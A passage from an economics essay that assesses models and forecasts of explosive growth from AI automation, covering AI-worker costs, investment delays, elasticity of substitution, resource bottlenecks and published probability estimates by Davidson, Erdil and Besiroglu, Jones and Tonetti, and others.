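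More saving could offset some of the wear. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that if equipment wears out at about 30% a year, saving 40% of output is enough for explosive growth, and they note that some East Asian countries have saved that much. Their calculation assumes a cost of $15,000. At $37,500, with AI hardware that lasts three years, the economy would have to save about 63%.

### Robots, falling prices and the first few years

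The $15,000 cost covers only computation, but many jobs involve physical work. Erdil and Besiroglu put the cost of industrial robots for tasks such as spot welding at around $100,000 each. If every AI worker needed one, the corrected cost would be $137,500 and growth would be about 6%, even if nothing wore out. If only a third needed one, the average cost would be about $71,000 and growth about 10%. Mass production could make robots much cheaper, and a robot can work longer hours than a person. Erdil and Besiroglu list the cost of robots with enough motor control for most physical work as an open question.

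The price of computation is also falling, and they cite an estimate that it halves about every 2.5 years. If that trend has continued since 2023, the corrected cost of an AI worker would be about $16,000 in late 2026, close to the figure they published, and growth without wear would be 28% a year. After ten years of this trend, the cost would be about $2,300 and growth would exceed 100% a year. The forecast therefore depends heavily on when AI becomes able to do all human work. If that happens soon, hardware may be too expensive for explosive growth in this model, but by the mid-2030s the mistake in the published figure would hardly matter.

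These calculations assume that demand for AI workers does not push up their price. That is least plausible at the start, when purchases would be largest. Machines and buildings would be plentiful at that point compared with workers, so investors would put all their savings into AI workers. If they saved 20% of US output and each AI worker cost $37,500, they could buy about 107 million in the first year, adding to a workforce of 180 million humans. Output growth would start at about 41%, drop below 30% after two years and reach its long-run rate of 16% after nine. Output would by then have risen about ninefold.

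In 2023 Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million simulated workers. The United States alone would therefore have to buy more than the entire 2023 stock in one year, without driving up the price. The initial surge is possible only if chip production has expanded enormously before AI can replace people, or can expand very quickly afterwards.

In Hammond's pizza example, AI workers add output but no consumers. This problem is greatest in a model without technological progress, because nobody invents new products. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge the problem but argue that in most countries, raising average living standards to those of the wealthiest residents would multiply output by orders of magnitude with no new technology. This seems a good reply for the first tenfold or hundredfold increase, provided resources are plentiful. Output that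 grows by 30% a year increases tenfold in about 9 years and a hundredfold in about 18.

### Investment delays

Factories, power stations and data centres take time to build, so money that people save today does not become working equipment at once. Erdil and Besiroglu represent this with an equation for realised investment, I:

dI/dt = η × (s × Y − I)

Realised investment moves towards planned investment, s × Y, at a speed η, and the average delay is 1/η years. If growth would be g* without delays, it becomes

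g = (η/2) × (√(1 + 4g*/η) − 1)

The table applies this formula to an economy that would otherwise grow at 3% and one that would otherwise grow at 30%.

| Average delay | Growth if it would otherwise be 3% | Growth if it would otherwise be 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.9% | 24% |
| 3 years | 2.8% | 19% |
| 5 years | 2.6% | 16% |
| 10 years | 2.4% | 13% |

Investment delays matter little at today's growth rates but much more in a fast-growing economy. With a three-year delay, the equipment that starts work this year was funded by savings from, on average, three years ago. At 3% growth, the economy was only slightly smaller then, but at 30% growth it was less than half its current size. Experience with ordinary growth is therefore a poor guide to how much delays would matter after full automation.

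Erdil and Besiroglu's main text describes the effect of delays as "only a minor reduction", but in their appendix delays cut growth to roughly 60% of its original rate. They also understate the importance of delays through a slip in the appendix, where they write that a dollar of capital produces two-thirds of a dollar of output a year. Their 30% growth with 20% saving requires $1.50. They therefore conclude that delays matter only if they are much longer than 18 months, when the correct figure is 8 months.

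With a three-year delay, an economy can grow at 30% only if its investment returns are high enough to produce 57% growth without delays. At a saving rate of 20%, returns that high require an AI worker to cost about $6,000. At the corrected cost of $37,500, a three-year delay lowers growth from 16% to 12%. Delays alone would not return growth to ordinary levels, but they would lower a forecast of just above 30% to below 30%.

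### Models that predict infinite output

Davidson lists infinite output among the objections to models of explosive growth. Solow raised this objection to constant returns to capital in 1994, noting that economists worried about slightly diminishing returns but ignored slightly increasing ones. In his example, output equals capital raised to the power 1.05, people invest 10% of output, and the capital stock is worth about one year's output. He calculated that a country like Germany or France would then reach infinite output in about 200 years.

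Solow considered whether defenders of the theory could answer his objection by putting the date when output becomes infinite a million years away. He replied that α would then have to be so close to 1 that nobody could tell the difference. His argument is convincing against a theory that claims to explain permanent steady growth, but much less damaging to a twenty-year forecast. In his example, growth starts at 10% and is only 11% after two decades. If capital is worth 3.5 years of output, as in the US figures that Erdil and Besiroglu use, growth starts at about 3% and output becomes infinite after about 700 years. Solow warned that such a calculation "should never be taken literally".

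Defenders of these forecasts usually reply that growth models apply only within a limited range. This reply is useful only if they say how wide the range is and check that their forecast stays inside it. Erdil and Besiroglu give a rough estimate based on energy. People use about 0.01% of the solar energy that reaches the Earth. If each AI worker needs as much energy as a person uses today, they estimate that there is enough energy for a workforce 1,000 to 10,000 times as large as today's population. Computation alone would allow an expansion of about ten million times.

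If the equation applies only until capital has grown 10,000-fold, the economy in the example that starts at 30% growth reaches that limit after 25 years with an α of 1.05, 31 years with an α of 1 and 39 years with an α of 0.95. With an α of 1.05, the equation gives infinite output in year 67, more than 40 years after it stops applying. The figures for the first 20 years are all within the limit. Better energy efficiency would raise the limit, while shortages of materials or suitable land could end the expansion sooner.

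Treating these models as valid only up to a 10,000-fold expansion also rules out some routes to explosive growth. If α is 1.05, capital must grow 10^20-fold for growth to rise from 3% to 30%, which is far beyond any limit based on the Earth's energy. In the research model, with d at 1, r at 0.32 and progress proportional to research effort, output must grow about 13,000-fold for the growth rate to rise tenfold, which still exceeds the 10,000-fold limit. Anyone who defends the models this way therefore can't rely on gradual acceleration from today's growth rate. AI has to raise growth substantially at the beginning, so the cost of AI workers matters even in a model with strongly increasing returns.

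A model can also fail long before the economy reaches a physical limit. Hammond argues that economists have no good reason to expect measured returns to persist far outside the conditions in which they measured them, and that they usually treat AK theory as a toy model. This objection applies even if infinite output is a harmless simplification, and it is more serious for longer forecasts. At 30% annual growth, the returns would have to hold while output grew fourteenfold over ten years, or 36,000-fold over forty.

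## How much the assumption of full automation decides

Hammond's remaining complaint, that forecasters assume what they set out to show, conflates two claims. The first is that growth accelerates if machines can cheaply do every job that people do. The second is a forecast that machines will be able to do this by some date and that nothing else will hold growth back.

The charge that explosive growth is an artefact of model assumptions only slightly weakens the conditional claim about what would follow from full automation, because full automation alone does not guarantee explosive growth. Growth is still slow if AI workers are expensive, and it eventually fades if r + d is below 1. The charge weakens the forecast more, because the forecast requires full or nearly full automation to actually happen.

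Erdil and Besiroglu sometimes blur the conditional and unconditional claims about explosive growth. In their introduction, they give about even odds that widespread automation and explosive growth will both happen this century. In their discussion, they give even odds of explosive growth if AI able to do most or all tasks arrives. Both statements can be right only if such AI is almost certain to arrive this century, and Erdil and Besiroglu leave the case for its arrival to other work.

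How much a forecast depends on complete automation, as opposed to automation of most tasks, is a question about the elasticity of substitution.

### Why the elasticity matters more than α

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input or task can stand in for another. It is exactly 1 in the Cobb-Douglas function. A more general formula allows any constant value:

Y = [a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

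Here ρ = (σ − 1)/σ, where σ is the elasticity, so ρ is positive when σ is above 1 and negative when σ is below 1. Suppose capital K and labour L both start at 1 and a is one-third. The returns to capital, α, then start at one-third whatever the elasticity. The table shows what happens when capital grows while the number of workers stays fixed.

| Elasticity σ | Output when capital is 10 | Output when capital is 1,000 | α when capital is 1,000 |
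|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.0 | 126 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 10 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 0.0005 |

With an elasticity of 2, α rises towards 1 as capital accumulates, so the economy approaches the AK model even if nobody assumes that α is 1. With an elasticity of 0.5, α falls towards zero as capital accumulates, and output can never exceed 1.5. While people still do some of the work, α therefore changes with the amount of capital, and Hammond's question of whether it is below, at or above 1 has no fixed answer.

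An elasticity above 1 makes lasting growth from capital alone possible, but not necessarily fast. In the first row, output approaches one-ninth of K. If capital is initially worth 3.5 years of output and people save 20% of their income, long-run growth is only about 0.6% a year, ignoring wear and tear and technological progress.

Most estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour are below 1. Jones and Tonetti (2026) cite three sources in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*: a review of many studies that argues for an average of 0.3, and two recent papers with estimates of 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. Erdil and Besiroglu use a range of 0.45 to 0.87.

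These estimates don't rule out acceleration under full automation. In Jones and Tonetti's model, machines and people are perfect substitutes within each task, but the tasks are complements, so doing more of one cannot make up for doing too little of another. A low elasticity of substitution between tasks limits growth only while some essential task depends on an input that investment cannot multiply. If machines can do every task, the supply of people no longer limits growth in this way.

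### Essential tasks and Baumol's cost disease

The argument about essential tasks goes back to the economist William Baumol, who described in 1967 how costs rise in the parts of an economy where productivity does not grow. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) applies the argument to AI and suggests that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is essential and hard to improve.

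When machines take over a task, its output becomes cheap. If people need the products of all tasks in fairly fixed proportions, they don't buy enough extra to make up for the lower price, so they spend a smaller share of their income on that output and a larger share on whatever still needs human labour. Hammond gives the example of televisions, which have become cheap while health care and child care have become more expensive.

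Automating more tasks raises capital's share of income, while falling prices for the tasks already automated lower it. If the two effects offset each other, growth can be steady and capital's share can stay well below 100% even when machines do nearly all tasks. The same can happen in research, where the tasks left to people can prevent explosive growth.

Jones and Tonetti call such tasks weak links. Some of their evidence comes from computers. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the share of US business income that pays for computers has fallen from about 4.3% in 2000 to 3.0%. An elasticity below 1 would produce this pattern. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the share rose from 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, when computers were also getting cheaper.

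They also calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. Output would rise by the factor

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

where s is the share of income that those tasks earn today. Software earns about 2%, so infinite software would make the economy only 2% richer with an elasticity of 0.5. If machines did all cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti put at a third of the economy, output would rise by a little under 20% with an elasticity of 0.3. With an elasticity of 0.75 it would more than triple.

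The assumption that nothing else changed is a strong one, because it leaves the people who used to do cognitive work idle. If they all moved to the remaining tasks and were just as productive there, the gain with an elasticity of 0.3 would be nearly 80%.

### What partial automation is worth

Erdil and Besiroglu accept that tasks are complements but reply that partial automation could still raise output enormously. They imagine an economy that has a fixed total of inputs and can assign them to any task. At first it divides them equally. Machines then take over all but a fraction f of the tasks and do them so cheaply that the automated tasks no longer limit output.

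With f at 10% and ρ at −1 (an elasticity of 0.5), output rises for two reasons. Abundance in the other 90% of tasks multiplies output by f^(1/ρ), which is 10. The economy can also move all its inputs to the remaining tasks, which then get ten times as much each. Together these raise output 100-fold. The general formula is

gain = f^((1−ρ)/ρ)

which is the same as (1/f)^(1/(1−σ)). The table gives the gain for several cases, how long it could sustain growth of 30% a year, and the average growth it would add if it took 50 years.

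| Tasks left to people (f) | Elasticity σ | Gain in output | Years of 30% growth | Growth if spread over 50 years | Gain if inputs cannot move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7 | 2,154-fold | 29 | 17% | 215-fold |
| 10% | 0.5 | 100-fold | 18 | 9.6% | 10-fold |
| 10% | 0.3 | 27-fold | 13 | 6.8% | 2.7-fold |
| 25% | 0.5 | 16-fold | 11 | 5.7% | 4-fold |
| 25% | 0.33 (ρ = −2) | 8-fold | 8 | 4.2% | 2-fold |

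All of these gains are one-off, and afterwards growth depends on how fast people improve at the remaining tasks. But the definition of explosive growth does not require it to last, so even the 8-fold gain would qualify if it arrived within eight years. None of the gains in the table would make average growth explosive if they were spread over 50 years.

Erdil and Besiroglu draw different conclusions from the values in the last row. When they discuss people's preference for human services, they treat these values as enough for explosive growth if the change takes less than a decade. When they discuss AI that is too unreliable to use without supervision, they find it quite plausible that the same values would block explosive growth. Both conclusions can be correct because the values determine the size of the gain but not how quickly it happens.

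Whether workers can change occupations, shown in the last column, matters as much as the elasticity. If they cannot, the 100-fold gain shrinks to 10-fold and the 8-fold gain to a doubling. A doubling could sustain 30% growth for less than three years. With retraining, the real figure would probably be somewhere in between. Machines also never provide infinite input. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that if AI adds at most nine times the existing input on each task, output can rise at most tenfold, even with full automation.

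Erdil and Besiroglu also use estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour as a guide to the elasticity between tasks. Jones and Tonetti argue that the capital-labour elasticity is an upper limit on the task elasticity. When wages rise, firms hand more tasks to machines, so capital and labour look easier to substitute than tasks are. This argument seems right, and it makes a large difference. Erdil and Besiroglu say that blocking a massive increase in output would take a ρ below about −2, which they think may be outside the plausible range. Jones and Tonetti's main value for the task elasticity, 0.3, implies a ρ of −2.3.

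Nobody has a good estimate of f. Erdil and Besiroglu think 5% to 10% is realistic for tasks that people value only when other people do them. But f also includes work that the law reserves for people, decisions that nobody trusts AI to make, and jobs where a machine costs more than a worker. They concede that this argument doesn't show that f should be below 25%.

They doubt that legal limits would last, and cite England's attempt to keep its industrial technology at home by banning skilled workers from emigrating and firms from exporting machinery. Smugglers evaded the bans from the 1780s, and Parliament had repealed them by the 1840s. The comparison is only partly helpful, because those laws tried to stop knowledge from crossing a border, whereas inspectors can visit hospitals to enforce a rule that a doctor must approve every treatment.

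### How fast the last tasks go

The speed of the gain depends on how automation proceeds when few human tasks are left. In the 100-fold case, if machines take over 2% of the original tasks every year, output grows by about 4% in the first year. By year 42 only 16% of the tasks remain, so automating another 2% of the original tasks removes an eighth of the bottleneck. Growth then exceeds 30% a year for three years, until year 45, when 10% of the tasks are left.

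Suppose instead that machines take over 2% of the *remaining* tasks every year. Growth is then constant at about 4%, and the same 100-fold gain takes 115 years. Erdil and Besiroglu rely on the first pattern when they argue that the gains from automation come late and fast. In Baumol's account of steady growth, automation follows the second pattern.

Jones and Tonetti's history of US automation looks more like the second pattern. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the tasks that American businesses have always had to do and to judge how far machines had taken over each. By its estimates, machines did 33% of the tasks in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. The share left to people fell by a fairly steady 1.7% a year, while the number of newly automated tasks shrank.

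They build these figures into a model in which automation and research speed each other up, with an elasticity of 0.3. They run it assuming either that machines keep improving at the pace of the whole private business sector or that all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry have.

| | Pace of the business sector | Pace of the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 percentage points a year | 9.5 percentage points a year |
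| Growth before the paths diverge | 2.5% by 2075 | over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| If machines eventually do every task | explodes in the distant future | infinite income before 2060 |
| If 3% of tasks always need people | eventually falls to a low rate | eventually falls to a low rate |

At the business-sector pace, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than if growth had never accelerated. Whether machines will eventually do all tasks or only 97% of them makes no visible difference for about 75 years, but it makes a large difference in the long run. In a middle case, where the share of human tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it, growth eventually settles at 19% a year.

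That long-run figure is extremely sensitive to Φ, Jones and Tonetti's measure of feedback, which works like the loop gain γ and equals 0.95 in this case. A Φ of 0.97 would give long-run growth of 32%, and a Φ above 1 would give growth that accelerates without limit. In their approximate formula, raising the elasticity from 0.3 to 0.5 increases Φ to about 1.3. The model's results are therefore fragile for the distant future, but not for the next few decades.

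The inputs are also uncertain. Jones and Tonetti call their use of ChatGPT "heroic", and if the true rate of automation were half of ChatGPT's estimate, the 3.6-point gap between machines and people would shrink to 0.1. They mark the paper as preliminary, and its numbers have changed. A February seminar summary, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), attributes around half of past growth to automation. In the paper's March version, freezing automation in 1950 would have removed 87% of later productivity growth. Growth in the computer-industry case reaches almost 10% in the March paper and 13% in Jones's slides, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026).

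Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement over AI and growth to whether weak links are a serious constraint. Bayesian Investor, in the blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects growth of at least 30% by 2040 and argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. Bayesian Investor thinks Jones and Tonetti are wrong mainly about when that will happen. They expect people to go on caring for patients with dementia, rewiring old buildings and running kindergarten classes for several decades, whereas Bayesian Investor expects robots to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires.

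The mathematical point is correct, since the one-off gain grows without limit as f approaches zero at any elasticity below 1. The date is much less certain. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, so they could hardly show a recent break in the trend. But the evidence for a break comes mostly from tests of cognitive work, and only a few demonstrations of robot dexterity support extending it to physical work. Jones's counterexample is the self-driving car, which has taken more than 20 years to develop since a 2005 race for driverless vehicles.

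The two sides are closer on the size of the gain than on its speed. In Jones and Tonetti's equations, output per person rises to about 8.5 times today's level if machines go from doing 81% of tasks to doing 95% of them with unlimited productivity, and workers move freely to the rest. This is slightly more than in Erdil and Besiroglu's pessimistic case. Growth would be explosive if the increase took eight years, but at the historical rate of 1.7% a year, it would take almost 80.

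### What the GATE model finds

The research organisation Epoch AI built GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), a model that links investment in chips and software to the share of tasks that AI can do. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth in GATE's standard simulation can exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% a year requires AI to be able to do about 50% to 70% of tasks. These shares include tasks that AI can do but people still do.

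They explain the result by how quickly investment can increase AI labour. More chips, better chips and better algorithms all add to AI labour at once, and human workers move to the tasks that AI cannot do. GATE's standard value for ρ is −0.65, an elasticity of about 0.6. With that value, the one-off formula gives a gain of up to 2.5-fold from automating 30% of tasks, which is enough for five years of growth at 20%. This makes the result less surprising, provided that AI labour is plentiful and automation happens quickly.

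Potlogea and Ho consider the standard simulation far too aggressive. It predicts 23% growth in 2027, which they call extremely unlikely. They therefore add three obstacles: AI developers capture only part of the value they create, investors doubt that full automation is possible, and workers cannot switch tasks. With all three, growth is 12% when AI can do 40% of tasks, and it becomes explosive only around full automation.

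The model's investment figures are a good reason for caution. In the standard simulation, the best policy for 2025 was to invest $25 trillion in AI, about a quarter of world output and 50 times the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had announced for their Stargate data centres. Adding the first two obstacles still leaves investment at around 15% of world output. Potlogea and Ho suggest several reasons for the gap between the model and actual investment, including fear of future taxes and regulation, but cannot say which matters most. It is more likely that the model leaves out something investors can see than that they are making a huge mistake.

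GATE does not separately model robots or the time firms need to adopt new technology. It also leaves out general productivity growth, and including it would speed up the growth it forecasts. The model is good evidence that bottlenecks of ordinary strength need not prevent a large acceleration before full automation, but its thresholds of 30%, 50% and 70% depend on a scale of investment that nobody has attempted.

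### Land, energy and materials

Full automation removes labour as a bottleneck, but other inputs would still be hard to increase through investment. Erdil and Besiroglu consider land, energy and slow-to-build capital the most plausible of these. Built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. If output needed built-up land in a fixed proportion, it could grow 67-fold before the land ran out, which would take 16 years at 30% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that energy use could grow roughly thousandfold, which would take 26 years at the same rate.

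Resource shortages could limit growth sooner. Hammond quotes the historian Ian Morris, who says the world doesn't have enough of the resources people now use to produce 30 times today's output. At 30% annual growth, the economy would reach that level in 13 years. Morris concludes that production would have to change profoundly, not that growth must stop. AI systems doing research might find substitutes for scarce materials, but they would have to do so within a few years.

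In the example from Trammell and Korinek, where land earns 5% of income, fixed land slows growth without setting a ceiling on output only because the elasticity of substitution between land and everything else is 1. If the elasticity were 0.5 and technology did not improve, output could never exceed 20 times its initial level, however many machines and AI workers people built. An elasticity of 0.3 would lower the ceiling to 3.6 times. Building on more land raises the ceiling in proportion, and so does technology that uses land more efficiently. A small share of income today, whether it goes to land or to kindergarten teachers, is therefore weak evidence that an input will remain unimportant.

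Erdil and Besiroglu also estimate the risk of an unknown bottleneck from history. Growth has accelerated by about one and a half orders of magnitude since the agricultural era, with one bottleneck, when population stopped rising with output. A simple statistical rule gives a 40% chance of another bottleneck before growth accelerates tenfold. They settle on a substantially lower probability, partly because rapid growth in the number of AI workers could produce explosive growth for a time even if a bottleneck later ended it. A single past event is too little evidence for much confidence in either estimate.

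To show how fast an economy can build capital, they cite China, which sustained growth of about 10% a year and reached 15% in its best years. Explosive growth needs only twice that peak, or 30% a year. Hammond answers that China was catching up from a low base. He compares the step to accelerating in a car, where passengers can survive going from 0 to 60 miles per hour in four seconds but not from 60 to 600. China could copy factories and technologies that already existed elsewhere, so its growth is better evidence of how fast people can build than of how fast a leading economy can decide what to build.

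### Whether people would buy the output

Hammond's last objection is that demand would fall short, because AI workers add output but no consumers. He argues that if owners of capital spent all their income on more capital, production would outrun consumption, profits would collapse, and the new capital would sit unused, like China's empty cities. Even rich consumers can consume only so much in a 24-hour day.

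Part of this objection is about the mix of products. A reviewer of Davidson's 2021 report argued that demand pulls the whole economy's growth towards that of the products that improve most slowly. Suppose people start by spending equal amounts on two products, and the supply of one grows by 30% a year and that of the other by 2%. The economy initially grows by 16% a year. If the elasticity of substitution between the products is 0.5, the fast-growing one becomes so cheap that it accounts for only 8% of spending after ten years, and the economy's growth falls to about 4%. If the elasticity is 2, people spend a growing share of their money on the fast-growing product, and after ten years growth has risen to about 24%.

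Erdil and Besiroglu show that this limit takes the same form as a limit on production. If people insist that other people perform a fraction f of services, measured output can rise by the factors in the earlier table, just as if machines could not perform those services. People already watch human chess players although computers play better. Using an f of 5% to 10% and an elasticity of 0.7, Erdil and Besiroglu expect output to rise by a factor of roughly one thousand to ten thousand. That estimate depends heavily on the elasticity. With Jones and Tonetti's 0.3, the same values of f give gains of only 27-fold to 72-fold.

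The mix of products limits growth less under full automation than it does today. Haircuts and child care improve slowly because they need human labour, but they could improve faster if customers accepted machines for them. The remaining limit would come from whatever people want specifically from other people. Hammond's example of the barista suggests that this demand may grow with income, since machines can already pour coffee but customers in rich cities pay a person $17.47 an hour plus tips to do it.

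Hammond's claim about overproduction is less convincing. Statistical agencies count investment as output, so an economy that mainly builds machines to build more machines can grow explosively as long as investors expect a use for them. A limit on how much people can enjoy also need not limit measured output. Hammond concedes that competition for status could keep measured output rising after material wants are satisfied, although it would then be a poor guide to well-being.

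A more serious difficulty is that prices fall as goods become abundant. Hammond points out that if we gained access to planets made of diamond, diamonds would immediately become as cheap as sand. If AI makes most goods this abundant, they will count for little in measured output, whose growth could stay below 30% while factories, energy use and computing expand much faster. Erdil and Besiroglu accept this possibility but reply that physical capacity matters in its own right, for example because it determines military strength. A forecast of explosive growth in world output could therefore be wrong even if the underlying physical transformation took place.

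## How a forecaster should weigh the models

A growth model shows what follows from given parameter values, but a forecaster has to decide how probable those values are. The forecaster must also define explosive growth precisely. Erdil and Besiroglu require only one year above 30%, but other forecasters require a decade of such growth, which is less likely. The worked example below uses the one-year definition and covers the period up to 2100.

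### From a threshold to a probability

In the research model, growth accelerates after full automation if r + d is above 1. With best guesses of 0.32 for r and 0.95 for d, the sum is 1.27, and the model's answer is a plain yes. That answer hides how uncertain both numbers are. Suppose instead that d has a normal distribution with a mean of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.10, that r has one with a mean of 0.32 and a standard deviation of 0.15, and that the two errors are independent. The sum then has a mean of 1.27 and a standard deviation of

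√(0.10² + 0.15²) ≈ 0.18

The threshold is 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, so about 93% of the distribution lies above it. The knife-edge case, in which r + d is exactly 1, has a probability of zero.

The 93% is only as good as the assumptions behind it. The table shows how it changes with them.

| Assumptions | Share beyond the threshold |
|---|---|
| d = 0.95 ± 0.10, r = 0.32 ± 0.15 | 93% |
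| The same, but the errors have a correlation of 0.5 | 89% |
| The same as the first row, but r averages 0.20 | 80% |
| r averages 0.20 and d averages 0.85 | 61% |

Some reasonable ways of measuring research effort give an r near 0.20. The errors could be correlated if, for example, scarce energy held back both factories and laboratories.

The forecaster then multiplies this share by the chance of full automation and the chance that no other obstacle, such as regulation or a shortage, keeps growth below 30%. If the first chance is 50% by 2070 and the second is 60%, the result is 0.93 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 28%. The forecaster should estimate each chance assuming that the earlier conditions hold, and should count each obstacle only once. If scarce land has already lowered d, for example, it should not also lower the 60%.

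The model itself could be wrong. Suppose the forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that it is a reasonable guide to an automated economy, and puts the chance of explosive growth at 5% if it is not. The forecast is then 0.7 × 28% + 0.3 × 5%, or 21%. Lowering the average r to 0.20 reduces the forecast only to 18%, whereas halving the chance of full automation reduces it to 11%. In this example, the forecast is more sensitive to the chance of full automation, which the growth models do not supply, than to r, their most disputed parameter.

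Doubt about a model can raise a forecast as well as lower it. Erdil and Besiroglu make this point about errors in measuring output. If statistical agencies may err in either direction, someone confident of explosive growth should become less confident, but someone confident that it won't happen should give it a higher probability.

### Why crossing the threshold settles neither the date nor the speed

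The 93% is the chance that growth accelerates, not the chance that it reaches 30% in time. If progress is proportional to research effort and nothing wears out, the research model settles onto a path where growth takes

n × (1/g₀ − 1/0.30) years

to rise from g₀ to 30%, with n = (r + d)/(r + d − 1). The closer r + d is to 1, the larger n becomes and the longer the wait. The last column of the table applies the distribution from the example and gives the chance that growth reaches 30% within thirty years of full automation.

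| Growth just after full automation | Years to reach 30% if r + d = 1.15 | Years to reach 30% if r + d = 1.27 | Chance of reaching 30% within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 230 | 141 | 0% |
| 10% | 51 | 31 | 47% |
| 20% | 13 | 8 | 88% |

The chance of acceleration is 93% in all three rows, but the chance of explosive growth within thirty years ranges from 0% to 88%. The difference comes from how fast the economy grows at the start, which depends mainly on the price of an AI worker. If growth starts above 30%, it is explosive whether or not r + d is above 1.

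The forecaster should therefore multiply by the chance of reaching 30% in time rather than by the share beyond the threshold. In the example, this lowers the forecast from 21% to 11% with a starting rate of 10%, and to 20% with a starting rate of 20%. A fuller calculation would also treat the starting rate as uncertain and repeat the simulation for many starting rates.

### How much agreement among models is worth

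Erdil and Besiroglu think the case for explosive growth is stronger because many kinds of growth model predict it, including models with and without research, with increasing, constant and decreasing returns, and with investment delays. But all these models assume that AI workers can replace people in most or all tasks and that investment can keep adding more AI workers. They also describe the whole economy with a few equations. If one of these assumptions is seriously wrong, all the models fail for the same reason.

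Suppose a forecaster starts with a 20% probability that automation would cause explosive growth, then finds five models that predict it. Each model is twice as likely to make that prediction if it is true as if it is false. Five independent predictions would raise the probability to 89%. If the models share the assumption that decides the result, they count as a single prediction, and the probability rises only to 33%. The right probability is somewhere in between, because the models differ in how they treat research and investment.

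The same caution applies to objections. Erdil and Besiroglu judge each counterargument separately on a scale where "unlikely" means 10% to 33% and "very unlikely" means 1% to 10%. They consider it unlikely that AI systems that don't reliably do what people want will block explosive growth, and unlikely that errors in the statistics will hide it. They call four other obstacles very unlikely: research becoming harder, people's preference for human services, physical limits, and whatever kept earlier technologies from speeding up growth. If the first two have a 20% chance each and the other four 5% each, the chance that at least one blocks or hides explosive growth is 48% if they are independent and 20% if they overlap as much as possible.

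Erdil and Besiroglu expect the bottlenecks to be substantially correlated, because a large number of very capable AI systems could find ways around several of them, while disappointing systems might get around none. This is a good reason not to multiply the probabilities of a long list of bottlenecks as if they were independent. A forecaster who becomes more confident that AI will be very capable should also become less confident that bottlenecks will prevent explosive growth.

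### The probabilities that forecasters have given

In his main text, Davidson gives a probability of more than 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time, and more than one-third that it then causes explosive growth. He multiplies these to get a probability of more than 10% that explosive growth happens this century. All three figures are lower limits rather than best guesses.

In an appendix, Davidson gives a best guess of about 30% for a stricter event, in which output per person grows by more than 30% a year for over ten years, starting before 2100. He estimates a 45% chance that a "virtual worker", an AI system able to do any job that a top remote worker can do, exists by 2080. This is a weighted average of three estimates. The one based on the cost of computation gets most of the weight and implies 50% after he adjusts it downwards. A survey of AI researchers implies 45%, and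 his own study of earlier technological goals implies 15%.

He then puts the chance that such AI would tend to cause explosive growth at 80%. He starts from the 80% weight he gives to theories in which new ideas drive growth, adds ten points because some other theories also predict explosive growth, and subtracts ten because possibly none of the theories applies once machines can replace all workers. A 25% chance of an unforeseen bottleneck lowers the result to 60%. He multiplies this by the 45% to get 27%, then adds a little for the chance of explosive growth without AI.

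Ten percentage points is a small allowance for the chance that every available theory fails in an economy unlike any that economists have measured. But Davidson does not claim much precision. He writes that on another day he might have said 15% or 60%, and that he would have chosen about 75% instead of 60% if he had directly estimated the chance of explosive growth given AI.

Erdil and Besiroglu describe Davidson's 30% chance of explosive growth as conditional on advanced AI, but it already accounts for the chance that such AI never arrives. His conditional figure is 60%. Erdil and Besiroglu's own estimate, given nearly complete automation, is "about as likely as not", which means 33% to 66% on their scale, and they call anything below 20% unreasonably low. Their introduction gives even odds that also account for the chance that automation doesn't happen. The two estimates are easier to reconcile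 because the 33% to 66% range is so wide.

In spring 2023 Besiroglu debated explosive growth with Matt Clancy, an economist at Open Philanthropy. In *The Great Inflection?*, they define it as at least ten times the average growth of the past century for at least a decade, which Clancy takes to mean about 20% per person a year. Besiroglu gives an 80% chance that AI able to match people arrives this century and a 65% chance that it then causes explosive growth, which makes a 52% chance of both. Clancy puts the chance that such AI would cause explosive growth at 10% to 20%, and most of that is for growth near the low end of the explosive range.

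| Forecaster | Event | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, main text | Growth above 30% by 2100 | None | More than 10% |
| Davidson, appendix | Over ten years above 30% per person, starting by 2100 | None | About 30% |
| Davidson, appendix | The same | AI that can replace workers | About 60% |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | One year above 30% this century | AI that can do most or all tasks | 33% to 66% |
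| Besiroglu, debate | A decade at ten times past growth | AI that can do most or all tasks | 65% |
| Clancy, debate | The same | The same | 10% to 20% |

Davidson and Besiroglu almost agree about what full automation would do. Their overall forecasts, about 30% and 52%, differ mostly because they disagree about how likely AI capable of it is. Evidence about AI progress could therefore bring their forecasts closer. It would do much less to settle Besiroglu's disagreement with Clancy, which is about the economy.

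Clancy accepts that Besiroglu describes the growth models fairly, but objects to using them so far outside past experience. Economists choose simplifications that do little harm in the case they want to explain, and nobody knows which of them will matter in a very different economy. Clancy expects many small obstacles to explosive growth to add up, even though none would be enough to prevent it by itself. Besiroglu ends the debate with a range of 25% to 75%, so he also makes some allowance for this.

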